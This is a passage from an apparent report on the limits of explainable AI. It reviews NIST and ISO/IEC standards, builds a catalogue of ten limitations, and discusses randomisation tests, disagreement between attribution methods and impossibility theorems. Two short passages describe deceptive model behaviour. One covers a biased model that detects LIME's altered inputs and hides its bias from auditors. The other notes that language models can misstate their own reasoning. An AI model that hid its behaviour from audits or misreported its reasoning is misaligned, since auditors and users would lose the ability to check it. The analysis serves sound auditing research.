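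Some of the principles guarantee little on their own. A clear but false explanation meets the requirements to supply an explanation and to make it meaningful, and only the explanation accuracy principle rules it out. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a face examiner who learns from an AI system which parts of two faces are useful for comparing them. This information can improve the examiner's judgement if it is accurate, but could lead to a wrong decision if it is not.

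Knowledge limits differ from the other items because they concern the system's answers as well as its explanations. In the report's example, a bird classifier receives a picture of an apple and should answer that it found no bird. If it names a species, the system has failed, whatever explanation it gives. This becomes a limitation of explainability when the explanation hides the failure, for example if a heat map highlights the apple's outline as neatly as it would a robin's. Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on developing and evaluating a system's ability to recognize its knowledge limits, so they left it out of their review of evaluation methods.

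The principles can also conflict. A detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most people, and a short, clear one may omit much of what the system did. A tornado warning gives people an instruction with almost no reason, which suits an emergency but would be useless to an engineer looking for a fault. Explanations can also expose trade secrets, particularly when someone combines many of them, so a company may have a motive to withhold explanations it could give.

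NIST loosened its wording on explanations between the draft and the final report. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) reported that the draft called for evidence or reasons for all of a system's outputs. The final version calls for evidence or reasons for "outputs and/or processes" and adds that some AI systems may not require explanations. A lender that published a general description of its scoring process but never told applicants why they were rejected would have fallen short of the draft, but could arguably satisfy the final wording.

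NISTIR 8312 and TS 6254 differ most on accuracy. TS 6254 accepts an explanation that favours comprehension over faithfulness, while NISTIR 8312 allows an explanation to leave out detail but not to misstate the reason for an output. NISTIR 8312 also cites research showing that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead users, so reproducing the predictions would not be enough to satisfy its accuracy principle. An organisation that claims to follow "the standards" on explainability should therefore specify which one.

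### Work at ISO/IEC, at IEEE and in Europe

ISO/IEC TR 24028, an older technical report from May 2020, covers the trustworthiness of AI. According to *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK, the report treats explainability as a way to mitigate the vulnerabilities of AI systems and threats to them. TR 24028 also surveys explanation methods and ways to evaluate them, and TS 6254 takes its definition of trustworthiness from it. Because TR 24028 presents explainability as a remedy, it may not rank explainability's limitations.

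IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, started two projects on explainable AI. According to *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (2021), IEEE approved the first in 2020 to produce an architectural framework with definitions, a taxonomy, application scenarios and methods for evaluating performance. IEEE published this framework in 2024 as a guide, which suggests approaches without requiring them. It approved the second project, P2976, in 2021 to set mandatory and optional requirements for a system to count as explainable. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) still cites the second project by its number, which suggests that IEEE has not finished it.

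None of the standards that CEN and CENELEC are preparing for the EU's AI Act is specifically about explainability. *Explainability in AI Policies* notes that their 2020 work programme named explainability as a key theme. The European Commission has since asked them to cover areas that include transparency and human oversight, and explainability would most naturally come under one of these. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a standard on quality management as published in 2026, and separate drafts on transparency and human oversight as still in development.

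These drafts belong to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose part on logging went to members for enquiry in May 2026. DIN (2026), the German standards body, dates its draft of the part on human oversight to September 2026. The parts on human oversight and transparency are both to contain requirements as well as guidance, so they could eventually oblige companies that rely on them to do more than choose a method. As drafts, they do not yet give a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC may adopt ISO/IEC documents that meet the Commission's request, but TS 6254 would be an awkward choice because it omits transparency and mostly describes methods.

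DIN's *Second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap AI* reports six overarching recommendations and more than 100 standardisation needs, to which more than 570 experts contributed. Its key topics include safety, testing and certification, medicine and financial services, but not explainability. DIN's summary does not establish whether the roadmap ranks its needs on explainability, or by what criterion, so it does not support a claim that German experts have ranked one limitation above another.

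Even a clear ranking of standardisation needs would not directly give a ranking of limitations. A committee may call a need urgent because a law is about to take effect or because companies use incompatible terms, but neither reason shows that the underlying limitation is severe. A severe limitation that nobody knows how to test would be a poor subject for a standard, so it might rank low.

### How a standard and a research list word instability

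An explanation is unstable if a small change to the input, random seed or settings alters it while the model's output stays the same. The manifesto by Longo and colleagues illustrates this problem with the input range, a setting that can alter SHAP's results.

In NISTIR 8312, Phillips and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues on saliency maps by writing that "a small change to the input can greatly change the output" and the attribution. If the model's output changed greatly, a different explanation might well be correct, so the summary, read literally, does not describe a defect in the explanation. It omits that the researchers shifted the inputs in a way that left the model's output unchanged. The result was worrying because some of the attributions changed anyway.

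Elsewhere, the report mentions a better test, whether similar inputs have similar explanations. It treats this as one way to evaluate explanation accuracy, so it counts instability as a sign of unfaithfulness rather than a separate limitation. This obscures the difference between the two, because a stable explanation can still be wrong. A method that always named income as the main reason would be perfectly stable, but unfaithful whenever the model relied on the postcode.

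Because of these differences, a tester following the manifesto would keep the applicant fixed and change the settings, while one following NIST would keep the settings fixed and change the applicant's income by a few pounds. A method could pass either test and fail the other, so anyone who combines the two entries under one name should record what changes and what has to stay the same.

### Why there are no pass marks

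These documents give an auditor little help in deciding whether an explanation is good enough. NISTIR 8312 sets no minimum score for explanations and notes that measures of accuracy may not be universal or absolute. TS 6254 includes a clause on evaluating explanations, but its stated scope is to describe approaches and offer guidance. DIN (2023) states that DIN SPEC 92001-3, its guide to explainability over a model's life cycle, is not a requirements specification. IEEE's P2976 is the main exception, at least in its aims.

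A committee has good reasons not to set a numerical threshold. The right level of detail depends on the audience, as the tornado warning shows, so one threshold would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Phillips and colleagues also report disagreement about the standard of comparison: some people would hold machines to a much higher standard than people, while others think it enough for a machine to do as well as a person. According to an analysis cited in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), the AI Act's provisions are also too abstract to make specific measures of explainability easy to define.

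A premature threshold could even do harm. NISTIR 8312 describes research in which a biased model detected the altered inputs that LIME relies on and treated them differently from real cases, so the explanation hid the bias. If a standard accepted a good LIME result as proof of fairness, a dishonest developer could build a biased model this way and still meet the standard.

Another reason is that committees need agreement, and members more easily agree to describe methods than to set a test that some of their own products would fail. It is hard to tell how much this matters in any particular case. Whatever the reason, an organisation can identify its stakeholders, choose a method for them and document every step, as TS 6254 suggests, and still give people explanations that misdescribe the model.

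Committees could specify a test without setting a pass mark. For instance, a standard could require a lender to run the same explanation with twenty random seeds and report how often the main reason changed. Auditors could then compare lenders, and regulators could set a threshold later, once they knew what results were normal.

The documents also do not indicate which limitations matter most. Phillips and colleagues observe that risk assessors often consider how likely a problem is and how large its impact would be. Estimates of both would help considerably in ranking the limitations, but NISTIR 8312 provides neither for any of its four principles.

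## Combining the lists into one catalogue

Estimating how likely a limitation is, or how much damage it does, requires defining it exactly. The published lists make this difficult because they describe the same limitation in different words and put several limitations under one heading. Anyone ranking the limitations therefore has to combine the lists into one catalogue first, and how they combine them can change which limitation ranks first.

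People who build taxonomies, or classification systems, do not always follow published methods carefully. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that users of a method that other researchers proposed in 2013 to replace ad hoc classification were still applying it inconsistently and without making clear what they had done. A cataloguer should therefore write down every decision so that others can check it.

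The database described in *The AI risk repository* (2024) is a useful model. It contains 1,725 AI risks from 74 documents, and researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain it. Its builders faced many of the same choices as anyone cataloguing explainability's limitations, although nearly all of those limitations would fit into just one of its 24 subdomains, "lack of transparency or interpretability".

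### From list items to entries

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the items from each list, keeping the original wording, the source and the version.
2. Rewrite each item as a limitation of a named kind of method.
3. Split any item that contains two problems.
4. Merge items that describe the same problem.
5. Drop anything that is not a limitation, and record the reason.

A good test for the third and fourth steps is whether one repair would solve two problems. For example, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that reviewers of an AI system's decisions may lack time, evidence or authority. Hiring more reviewers would give each one more time but would not show them how the model works. Only the missing evidence belongs in a catalogue of explainability's limitations, under lack of access. It is best to split items before merging them, or a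 second problem can disappear into an entry about something else.

Rewriting entries is probably the riskiest step, since the cataloguer may change what a source meant. *The AI risk repository* avoided this by extracting each risk as the original authors had presented it. Keeping the original presentation is harder with explainability, because many lists state goals instead of limitations. For instance, "Adjusting explanations to different stakeholders" has to become "the explanation does not serve the person who needs it" before anyone can ask how often it happens. Keeping the original wording beside the new wording at least lets readers judge whether the two mean the same thing.

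The repository's builders took an existing taxonomy of risks from language models, tried to fit their collected risks into it, and changed the categories whenever too many did not fit. This saves time, but they acknowledge that the starting taxonomy influences how they see the material. For example, someone who started from the 27 problems in the manifesto by Longo and colleagues, the broadest list on explainability, would have no obvious place for a language model's unreliable account of its own reasoning, or for an auditor who cannot see the model.

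The cataloguer can stop when a complete pass through the lists produces no new entries, merges or splits, and every entry contains at least one item from a published list.

### The ten entries

No published list contains exactly the ten entries below, and another cataloguer could reasonably have chosen eight or fifteen. The last column gives the clearest matches in published work, including documents that are not strictly lists of limitations.

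| Entry | Definition | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfaithful explanation | The explanation does not describe what the model computed | Afroogh and colleagues; Phillips and colleagues; Moshkovitz and colleagues |
| 2. Unstable explanation | A small change of input, random seed or setting changes the explanation though the output stays the same | Longo and colleagues; Afroogh and colleagues |
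| 3. Conflicting explanations | Accepted methods explain the same output differently and no rule says which to use | Afroogh and colleagues; Longo and colleagues, within another item |
| 4. Uninformative explanation | The explanation is correct but leaves the user's question about the model undecided | Longo and colleagues; Moshkovitz and colleagues |
| 5. Incomplete coverage | The method accounts for only part of a large model's computation | Longo and colleagues, under generative models |
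| 6. Unreliable stated reasoning | The reasons a language model writes down omit or misstate what determined its answer | Afroogh and colleagues |
| 7. Missing definitions and tests | There is no agreed statement of what an explanation must achieve, or test of whether it does | Longo and colleagues; Moshkovitz and colleagues |
| 8. No gain in human decisions | People decide no better, or worse, when they have the explanation | Longo and colleagues; Afroogh and colleagues; Kasneci and Kasneci |
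| 9. Wrong audience | The explanation does not serve the person who needs it | Longo and colleagues; Afroogh and colleagues; Phillips and colleagues |
| 10. Lack of access | Those who must explain or check the model cannot see its internals, data or documentation | ISO/IEC TS 6254, as the "closed box"; Kasneci and Kasneci, in part |

Two entries do not quite follow the procedure, because neither is a defect of a particular method. Missing definitions and tests are a shortcoming of the whole field, and lack of access usually results from a contract or a company's policy. Both are in the catalogue because they limit what an auditor or applicant can get from almost any explanation.

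Unreliable stated reasoning also overlaps with unfaithful explanation, since a language model that misstates its reasons has given an unfaithful explanation. The catalogue keeps them separate because of the repair test. A better attribution method would not improve a written chain of thought, and training a model to report its reasons honestly would not improve a heat map. But this choice gives unfaithfulness two of the ten places, which matters to anyone who counts entries.

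### A worked merge: unstable explanations

Most of entry 2 comes from two of the manifesto's problems: improving attribution methods and creating robust explanations.

Longo and colleagues describe attribution methods' sensitivity to settings as a major technical limitation. They note that the input range affects LIME and SHAP. Many gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, need a suitable sampling interval. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network to divide the output among the inputs, and the user has to apply different versions of it in different layers. Together, these examples can be stated as one limitation, "a change of settings can change a feature attribution while the model's output stays the same".

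The same item contains two more complaints. The first is that pixel saliency maps often do not suit laypeople, which belongs under "wrong audience". The second is that some methods are slow because they need many passes through the model. Slowness does not make an explanation worse, so the cataloguer leaves it out. But if a lender takes fewer samples to save time, the explanation may vary from run to run, and that variation belongs in entry 2.

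The item on robust explanations begins with small changes to the input that alter the explanation. It passes the repair test only partly, because fixing a method's settings would not stop it from reacting to such changes. Sensitivity to settings and sensitivity to input still share an entry because both leave the user with an explanation that might easily have been different. Someone studying repairs could justifiably separate them.

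Longo and colleagues add that explanations depend on which technique the analyst uses, which is a different problem. For example, one method might always give income as the main reason for a refusal, while another always gives the repayment record. Both methods would be perfectly stable, but that would not settle which to believe. This part therefore moves to entry 3, conflicting explanations. Afroogh and colleagues also separate the two problems, noting that different methods can give conflicting explanations of one output and that a single method can give inconsistent explanations for similar inputs with identical predictions.

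The proposed solutions are mixed up in the same way. For sensitivity to settings, Longo and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of explanation method and taking the majority view. This mainly addresses conflict between methods, and not very reliably, because the majority view can be wrong when most of the methods share a false assumption.

The boundary between entries 2 and 3 is partly a convention, since changing enough settings can turn one method into another. In this catalogue, choices within one named method belong to entry 2, and choices between named methods belong to entry 3.

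Longo and colleagues also write that a robust explanation requires a robust model. Entry 2 avoids most of this difficulty by covering only cases where the output stays the same, but even then the explanation may sometimes have to change. For example, a lender might accept anyone with either a high income or a long record of repayment. An applicant who meets both conditions and then loses some income may still be accepted, but now only because of the repayment record, so a faithful explanation would have to change. A new random seed can't justify a different explanation in this way, because the model and the applicant are the same. This difference is another reason to record what changed in each test.

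### What happens to the other items

Many items on the lists are useful but are not limitations themselves. These are some of the less obvious decisions about the manifesto.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts in images generated to show what a model responds to | Merge into entry 1 | The artefact may come from the image generator and not from the model |
| No agreed account of what understanding is | Merge into entry 7 | Philosophers disagree about whether a partly false explanation can provide understanding |
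| Explanations that do not reveal causes | Move to entry 8 | An engineer may take an input that predicts a breakdown for its cause, and repair the wrong thing |
| Employers who hide discrimination behind plausible explanations | Record as a harm under entry 1 | The defect is the same, but someone exploits it deliberately |
| User studies with unrepresentative participants | Record with the evidence | This weakens the evidence for other entries |
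| Unequal power between individuals and companies | Drop | A decision can be unfair even if the explanation of it is correct |

Other people might classify some of these items differently. The item on causes could go under entry 4 if the user were asking about the model, but the engineer in the example wants to know about the machine. Longo and colleagues say that their problems are often connected and could belong to several categories.

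Nobody has tested whether independent readers would sort the items into these ten entries in the same way. *The AI risk repository* has a similar weakness. Two of its researchers agreed on 21 of 23 papers when they practised deciding which to include, but a single reviewer classified each risk, and the team has not formally tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently. A simple test of this catalogue would be to have two people separately assign each of the manifesto's 27 problems to an entry or drop it. Frequent disagreement about an entry would suggest that it is defined too vaguely to rank.

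### What each entry records

Each entry has six fields, because ranking it requires more than a name and a definition. The table shows the fields, with entry 2 as an example.

| Field | Example: unstable explanation |
|---|---|
| Definition | A small change of input, random seed or setting changes the explanation though the output stays the same |
| Methods affected | Feature attribution, including LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods |
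| Who is harmed | Applicants who act on a reason that another setting would have replaced; lenders that have to defend the reason they gave |
| Kind of evidence | Measured |
| What could stand in for the explanation | An interpretable model, or running the model again with one input changed |
| Date last checked | October 2026 |

The evidence field uses four labels. "Proved" means that someone has derived the limitation mathematically under stated conditions, and "measured" means that an experiment has found it. "Reported by users" covers surveys and interviews, and "argued" covers claims that rest on reasoning alone. An entry can have several labels. The cataloguer should attach the labels to the original research, not to the lists that cite it, so that an experiment cited in three lists counts only once.

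The field for a substitute is easy to neglect, but a substitute can change how much a limitation matters. Afroogh and colleagues point out that doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical testing showed that it was effective. Testing could similarly show a hospital whether a diagnostic tool is accurate. But testing, like certification, would not explain a particular decision, so the field should state the substitute's purpose.

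### Choices that change a later ranking

Splitting a problem into more entries can raise or lower its place in a ranking. If instability were split into five entries, for different kinds of input, seed and setting, it would make up five of 14 entries (36%) instead of one of ten. A funder who glanced at the list might conclude that instability was the field's main problem.

The same split could make instability look unimportant in a vote. Suppose 30 experts each name the most serious limitation, and 15 choose instability, 8 choose wrong audience and 7 choose lack of access. Instability wins, but if its 15 votes were spread evenly over five narrower entries, each would get three and wrong audience would win. Asking experts to rate every entry separately avoids this, but five nearly identical entries could then take the top five places.

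Counting how often a topic appears in published lists does not avoid the problem either. In *The AI risk repository*, 62% of the risks arise after a system's release and 13% before it. The paper does not conclude that later risks matter more, because its database contains no evidence about their frequency or severity.

A ranking can also count some harm twice by scoring a cause and its symptom separately. One symptom that Afroogh and colleagues list is that explanations can backfire, partly because detailed ones can overload people. They also list a root cause, the paradox that explanations detailed enough to be faithful are too complex for most users, while simple ones misrepresent the model. Overload would count towards both scores.

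The repository handles causes by classifying every risk in two ways. One classification records whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. The other records the type of hazard or harm. Each risk's row therefore includes its cause, and causes do not need rows of their own.

The causes of the ten entries overlap somewhat. Missing tests allow unfaithful explanations to go unnoticed, so entry 7 contributes to the harm in entry 1. Both stay in the catalogue because an agreed test would expose unfaithful explanations without correcting them. But estimates of the benefit of solving each problem should not count the prevention of one wrong decision twice.

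### Retiring entries and keeping them current

An entry about one method is relevant only while people use that method. If everyone stopped using LIME, the entry "LIME's results depend on the range of its altered inputs" would become irrelevant, even if LIME's replacement had the same weakness. An entry about the underlying problem can stay relevant for longer. For example, much of the manifesto's item on artefacts concerns generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, and Longo and colleagues suggest newer diffusion models as a partial remedy. The underlying problem is that an image may show a flaw of the generator instead of a feature of the model being explained, and this can remain a problem after people stop using both kinds of generator.

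Entries can also be too broad. "Explanations can be misleading" would never go out of date, but no experiment could show that anyone had solved it. An entry should be general enough to still apply when methods change and specific enough to test.

A cataloguer can retire an entry when people no longer use any of the affected methods, or when researchers who did not invent a repair have shown that the repair works. If the repair works for only one method, the cataloguer should remove that method from the entry and keep the rest. Retired entries should stay visible, with a date and a reason, in case the problem returns in a new method.

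*The AI risk repository* describes twice-yearly reviews and a dated log of every update. Between May 2024 and March 2025, its maintainers received 44 suggested documents and included 22. By December 2025 they had received another 78 but included only nine of them. Perhaps they had already found most of the suitable documents, or the later suggestions were less relevant. Either way, the number of suggestions was a poor measure of how many documents were missing. The maintainers have also promised to announce on their website if the database becomes a static archive.

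A date on each entry is more informative than one date for the whole catalogue, because entries become outdated at different rates. The evidence on language models' stated reasoning may need rechecking every few months, since developers keep changing how they train the models. A proved limit needs rechecking mainly when someone finds an error in the proof or when people adopt methods the proof does not cover.

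## Whether explanations of single decisions describe the model

Much of the evidence about explainability concerns explanations of single decisions, such as a heat map for one X-ray or a list of reasons for one refused loan. This evidence relates to five limitations in the catalogue: unfaithful, unstable, conflicting and uninformative explanations, and missing definitions and tests. Researchers have shown that all five exist, but it is less clear how far each extends beyond the methods and models they examined.

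### Randomising a model's weights

An unfaithful explanation is hard to detect because nobody has the correct one to compare it with. Researchers can more easily check whether the explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image models with random numbers and compared the heat maps from before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as before, the original map cannot have described what the trained network learned.

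They randomised the layer nearest the output first and worked back towards the input, comparing the map with the original at each step. In another test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which does something similar for a late layer of the network. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed when the weights did. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. Because the outlines came from the picture rather than from what the network had learned, a neat outline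 of a bird might well mislead a user into thinking that the network had recognised the bird.

The result for Integrated Gradients was less clear. This method adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several parts of the network, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. But when they considered whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that the measured similarity in this experiment sometimes didn't match how similar the maps looked.

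Defenders of Integrated Gradients can reasonably reply that the method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible. Zero correctly measures how much the pixel's difference from black contributed, since there was no difference. This defense does not apply to guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed in any respect.

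### Newer versions of the test

Researchers still use the test, mostly to check their own methods. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffles the weights of a single layer and reports rank correlations between the original and new maps of 0.09 when starting at the output end, 0.30 when starting at the input end, and 0.11 when treating each layer separately. Such low correlations suggest that the explanations depend heavily on the weights.

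*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, an older image network. For some maps, the change showed up only in SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are in visual structure, which gave values of about 0.45 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the network layer by layer and uses 565 test images, but deliberately leaves SSIM out. A method could therefore appear to respond to the weights in one paper but not in the other.

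The clearest example of this problem comes from *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents an image model that produces its own heat map. After the researchers randomised all the weights, the amount of change in the map differed by measure. The old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern, which looks like a failure. But the most important tenth of the image regions overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce, and the ranking of the regions partly reversed. By cosine similarity alone, Integrated Gradients changed much more, with a value of 0.628.

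Cosine similarity can mislead. If a map gives four regions the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and randomisation changes them to 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the order has reversed completely. The cosine similarity is still 0.98, because all the values are positive and close together. Reports of randomisation tests should therefore include at least one measure based on ranks.

Controls also help. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a model of the Earth system, randomises all the model's weights with five different seeds. It compares the trained model's explanations with those of the randomised models and with the input, because an explanation that mostly copies the input would look plausible for any model. As controls, it compares the randomised models' explanations with each other and with the input.

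Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that always named the second most influential input as the main reason would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights changed, but it would always be wrong. The evidence for unfaithful explanations is therefore "measured". It is strong for a few methods, such as guided backpropagation, but it does not show how often the methods that pass are wrong.

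These experiments also assume that everyone involved is honest, but people with an interest in the outcome can make explanations misleading. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that such conflicts of interest defeat the purpose of requiring explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies one defence, in which an auditor or a group of users pools many decisions and explanations and checks that they are consistent. It proves bounds on how many queries this takes, and the results are not encouraging.

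### Explanations that change when the output does not

Conversely, a tester can look for unstable explanations by keeping the model's behaviour fixed and checking that the explanation stays the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, describes one version of this test, in which the tester adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel it. All later computations and the output are unchanged, so any change in the explanation is unwanted. This is the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues that the NIST report summarised imprecisely.

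Defenders can reply that testers sometimes accidentally change what the attributions measure. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount but the baseline is still a black image, black no longer means what it did before. Shifting the baseline by the same amount would restore the original attributions. This explains some failures, but also means a user who does not know the baseline cannot interpret the explanation.

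Retraining a model can also change its explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves in four lines that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information. Suppose a lender's data include both salary and income tax paid. Training the model twice might produce two equally accurate versions, one relying mostly on salary and the other mostly on tax. A faithful ranking has to put salary first for one version and tax first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is not to rank either input above the other, which makes the ranking incomplete.

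The preprint also examines methods that use an ensemble, a group of models instead of one. It identifies DASH as Pareto-optimal among these methods, meaning that none of the others does better on one of the three properties without doing worse on another. An ensemble might show the lender that salary and tax matter about equally, which helps in understanding the data. This is less useful to an applicant whom one particular model has refused, because that model may really have relied on her salary.

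The evidence that explanations are unstable is labelled "measured". For retrained models with collinear inputs it is also labelled "proved", although the proof is recent. Neither the measurements nor the proof establishes how often explanations are unstable for models in use.

### How often accepted methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input counted for or against the outcome. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

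The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They took enough samples for each method's results to stabilize, so random variation within a method is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. The study is therefore good evidence that conflicting explanations are a separate problem from unstable ones.

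The methods disagreed more about text than about data in tables. When Krishna and colleagues compared each method's 11 most important words, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. This measure is strict, because two methods could choose the same 11 words and still score zero if one list were shifted by one place. For photographs, LIME and SHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on what counts as an input.

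Some of the apparent agreement also means little, because the data on defendants had only seven inputs and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three inputs, so agreement could not fall below 60%, and two random lists would agree on 71% of inputs on average.

Krishna and colleagues then asked another group of researchers and practitioners how they resolved disagreements. They found that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do, but that figure is based on only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing their favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested using a measure of faithfulness. When the participants compared pairs of explanations, they chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, often because of its theory or because they thought it suited tabular data. The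 evidence for conflicting explanations is both "measured" and "reported by users", and the measurements are stronger because they don't depend on who agreed to answer.

### Two correct explanations with different leading reasons

Methods that disagree may be measuring different things. Even a single method can give different explanations of the same score, depending on the baseline used. Suppose a lender's score is 2 × income + 3 × repayment record, and an applicant with an income of 3 and a record of 4 scores 18. The lender explains her score by comparing her with a baseline applicant and multiplying each difference by its weight.

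| Baseline applicant | Contribution of income | Contribution of record | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 1, record 3 | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 | 3 × (4 − 3) = 3 | Income |
| Income 2.5, record 2 | 2 × (3 − 2.5) = 1 | 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 | Record |

Both baseline applicants score 11, so both explanations account for the same 7 points. If the first row describes a typical applicant under 30 and the second a typical applicant in her profession, the lender has answered two different questions. She scores higher than the typical young applicant mainly because of her income, and higher than the typical applicant in her profession mainly because of her repayment record. Both answers are correct, and both come from the same model and method.

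The catalogue lists the effect of changing a setting within one method under unstable explanations, but a difference in settings can also make two methods conflict. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, SHAP takes its baseline from the training data, while Integrated Gradients usually uses a single example. For this model, the two methods would agree exactly if they used the same baseline, but could give different leading reasons if each used its default. The plain gradient would give a third answer, 2 and 3, because it measures the effect of one more unit of each input, regardless of how many units the applicant has.

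This is probably the best defence of methods that disagree, and it suggests an easy improvement, which is to report the baseline with every attribution. But the problem remains because someone still has to choose the baseline, and a lender that wants to avoid talking about income can choose one that makes the repayment record look more important. The defence is also weaker for complex models, where nobody can check by hand that each method's result is correct for the question it is used to answer.

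*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. If their baselines correspond to different questions, it might even be better for them to disagree.

### What a correct attribution leaves undecided

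An attribution can be correct by its own definition and still not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, considers a user who wants to know how the model behaves near one example, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score. The user answers from the attribution alone, using a rule such as "if income's share is positive, a higher income helps".

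Sensitivity is the chance that the rule correctly answers "helps", and specificity is the chance that it correctly answers "hurts". In both cases Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst result over all the models in question. Their theorem states that, for any such rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit. The theorem has three conditions:

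- The method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are.
- The input can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough, as neural networks are, to include models that behave in either way near the applicant and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere.

The proof is easiest to follow with one input. Suppose the applicant's income is 3 and the baseline is 1. Completeness requires income's share to equal the score at 3 minus the score at 1. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0.2 at an income of 1 to 0.6 at 3, and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0.2 at an income of 1 to 0.8 at 2.5, then falls to 0.6 at 3 and keeps falling. Income's share is 0.4 in both models, but a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B.

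A rule that uses only the 0.4 has to treat both models alike. If it outputs "helps" with probability 0.7, it is right about model A 70% of the time and about model B 30% of the time. The two rates add up to 100% whatever the probability. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because the proof can use models whose score depends on income alone.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside it. They prove that for a simple family of curves with one input and a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied each input by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler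 methods, including the gradient and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

SHAP was never meant to answer this question. It divides up the difference between a score and a baseline, and it does so correctly in the example. But people also use it for other purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients did not affect survival results. That conclusion may be right, but the theorem shows that the values could not guarantee it.

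The theorem does not cover every case. If the user knows that the model is linear, they can recover it completely from the attributions. In the loan model with weights 2 and 3, dividing income's contribution by its difference from the baseline gives income's weight, 2, for both baselines (4 ÷ 2 and 1 ÷ 0.5). The gradient also reliably predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input.

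The most practical way around this problem is to run the model again with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect that a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the inputs. For ten inputs changed together, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting this, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a lender checking the effect of income alone needs only about five runs.

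### When a local explanation tells the user something definite

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete and linear attributions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether an explanation of one decision reveals anything substantial about the model that the user did not already know.

They start with all the models that the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. Then they keep only those for which the explanation would also be the same. The explanation is informative if this smaller group is less flexible than the group before it. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model in a group can match labels assigned by tossing a coin:

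$$R_n(G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in G} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \cdots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

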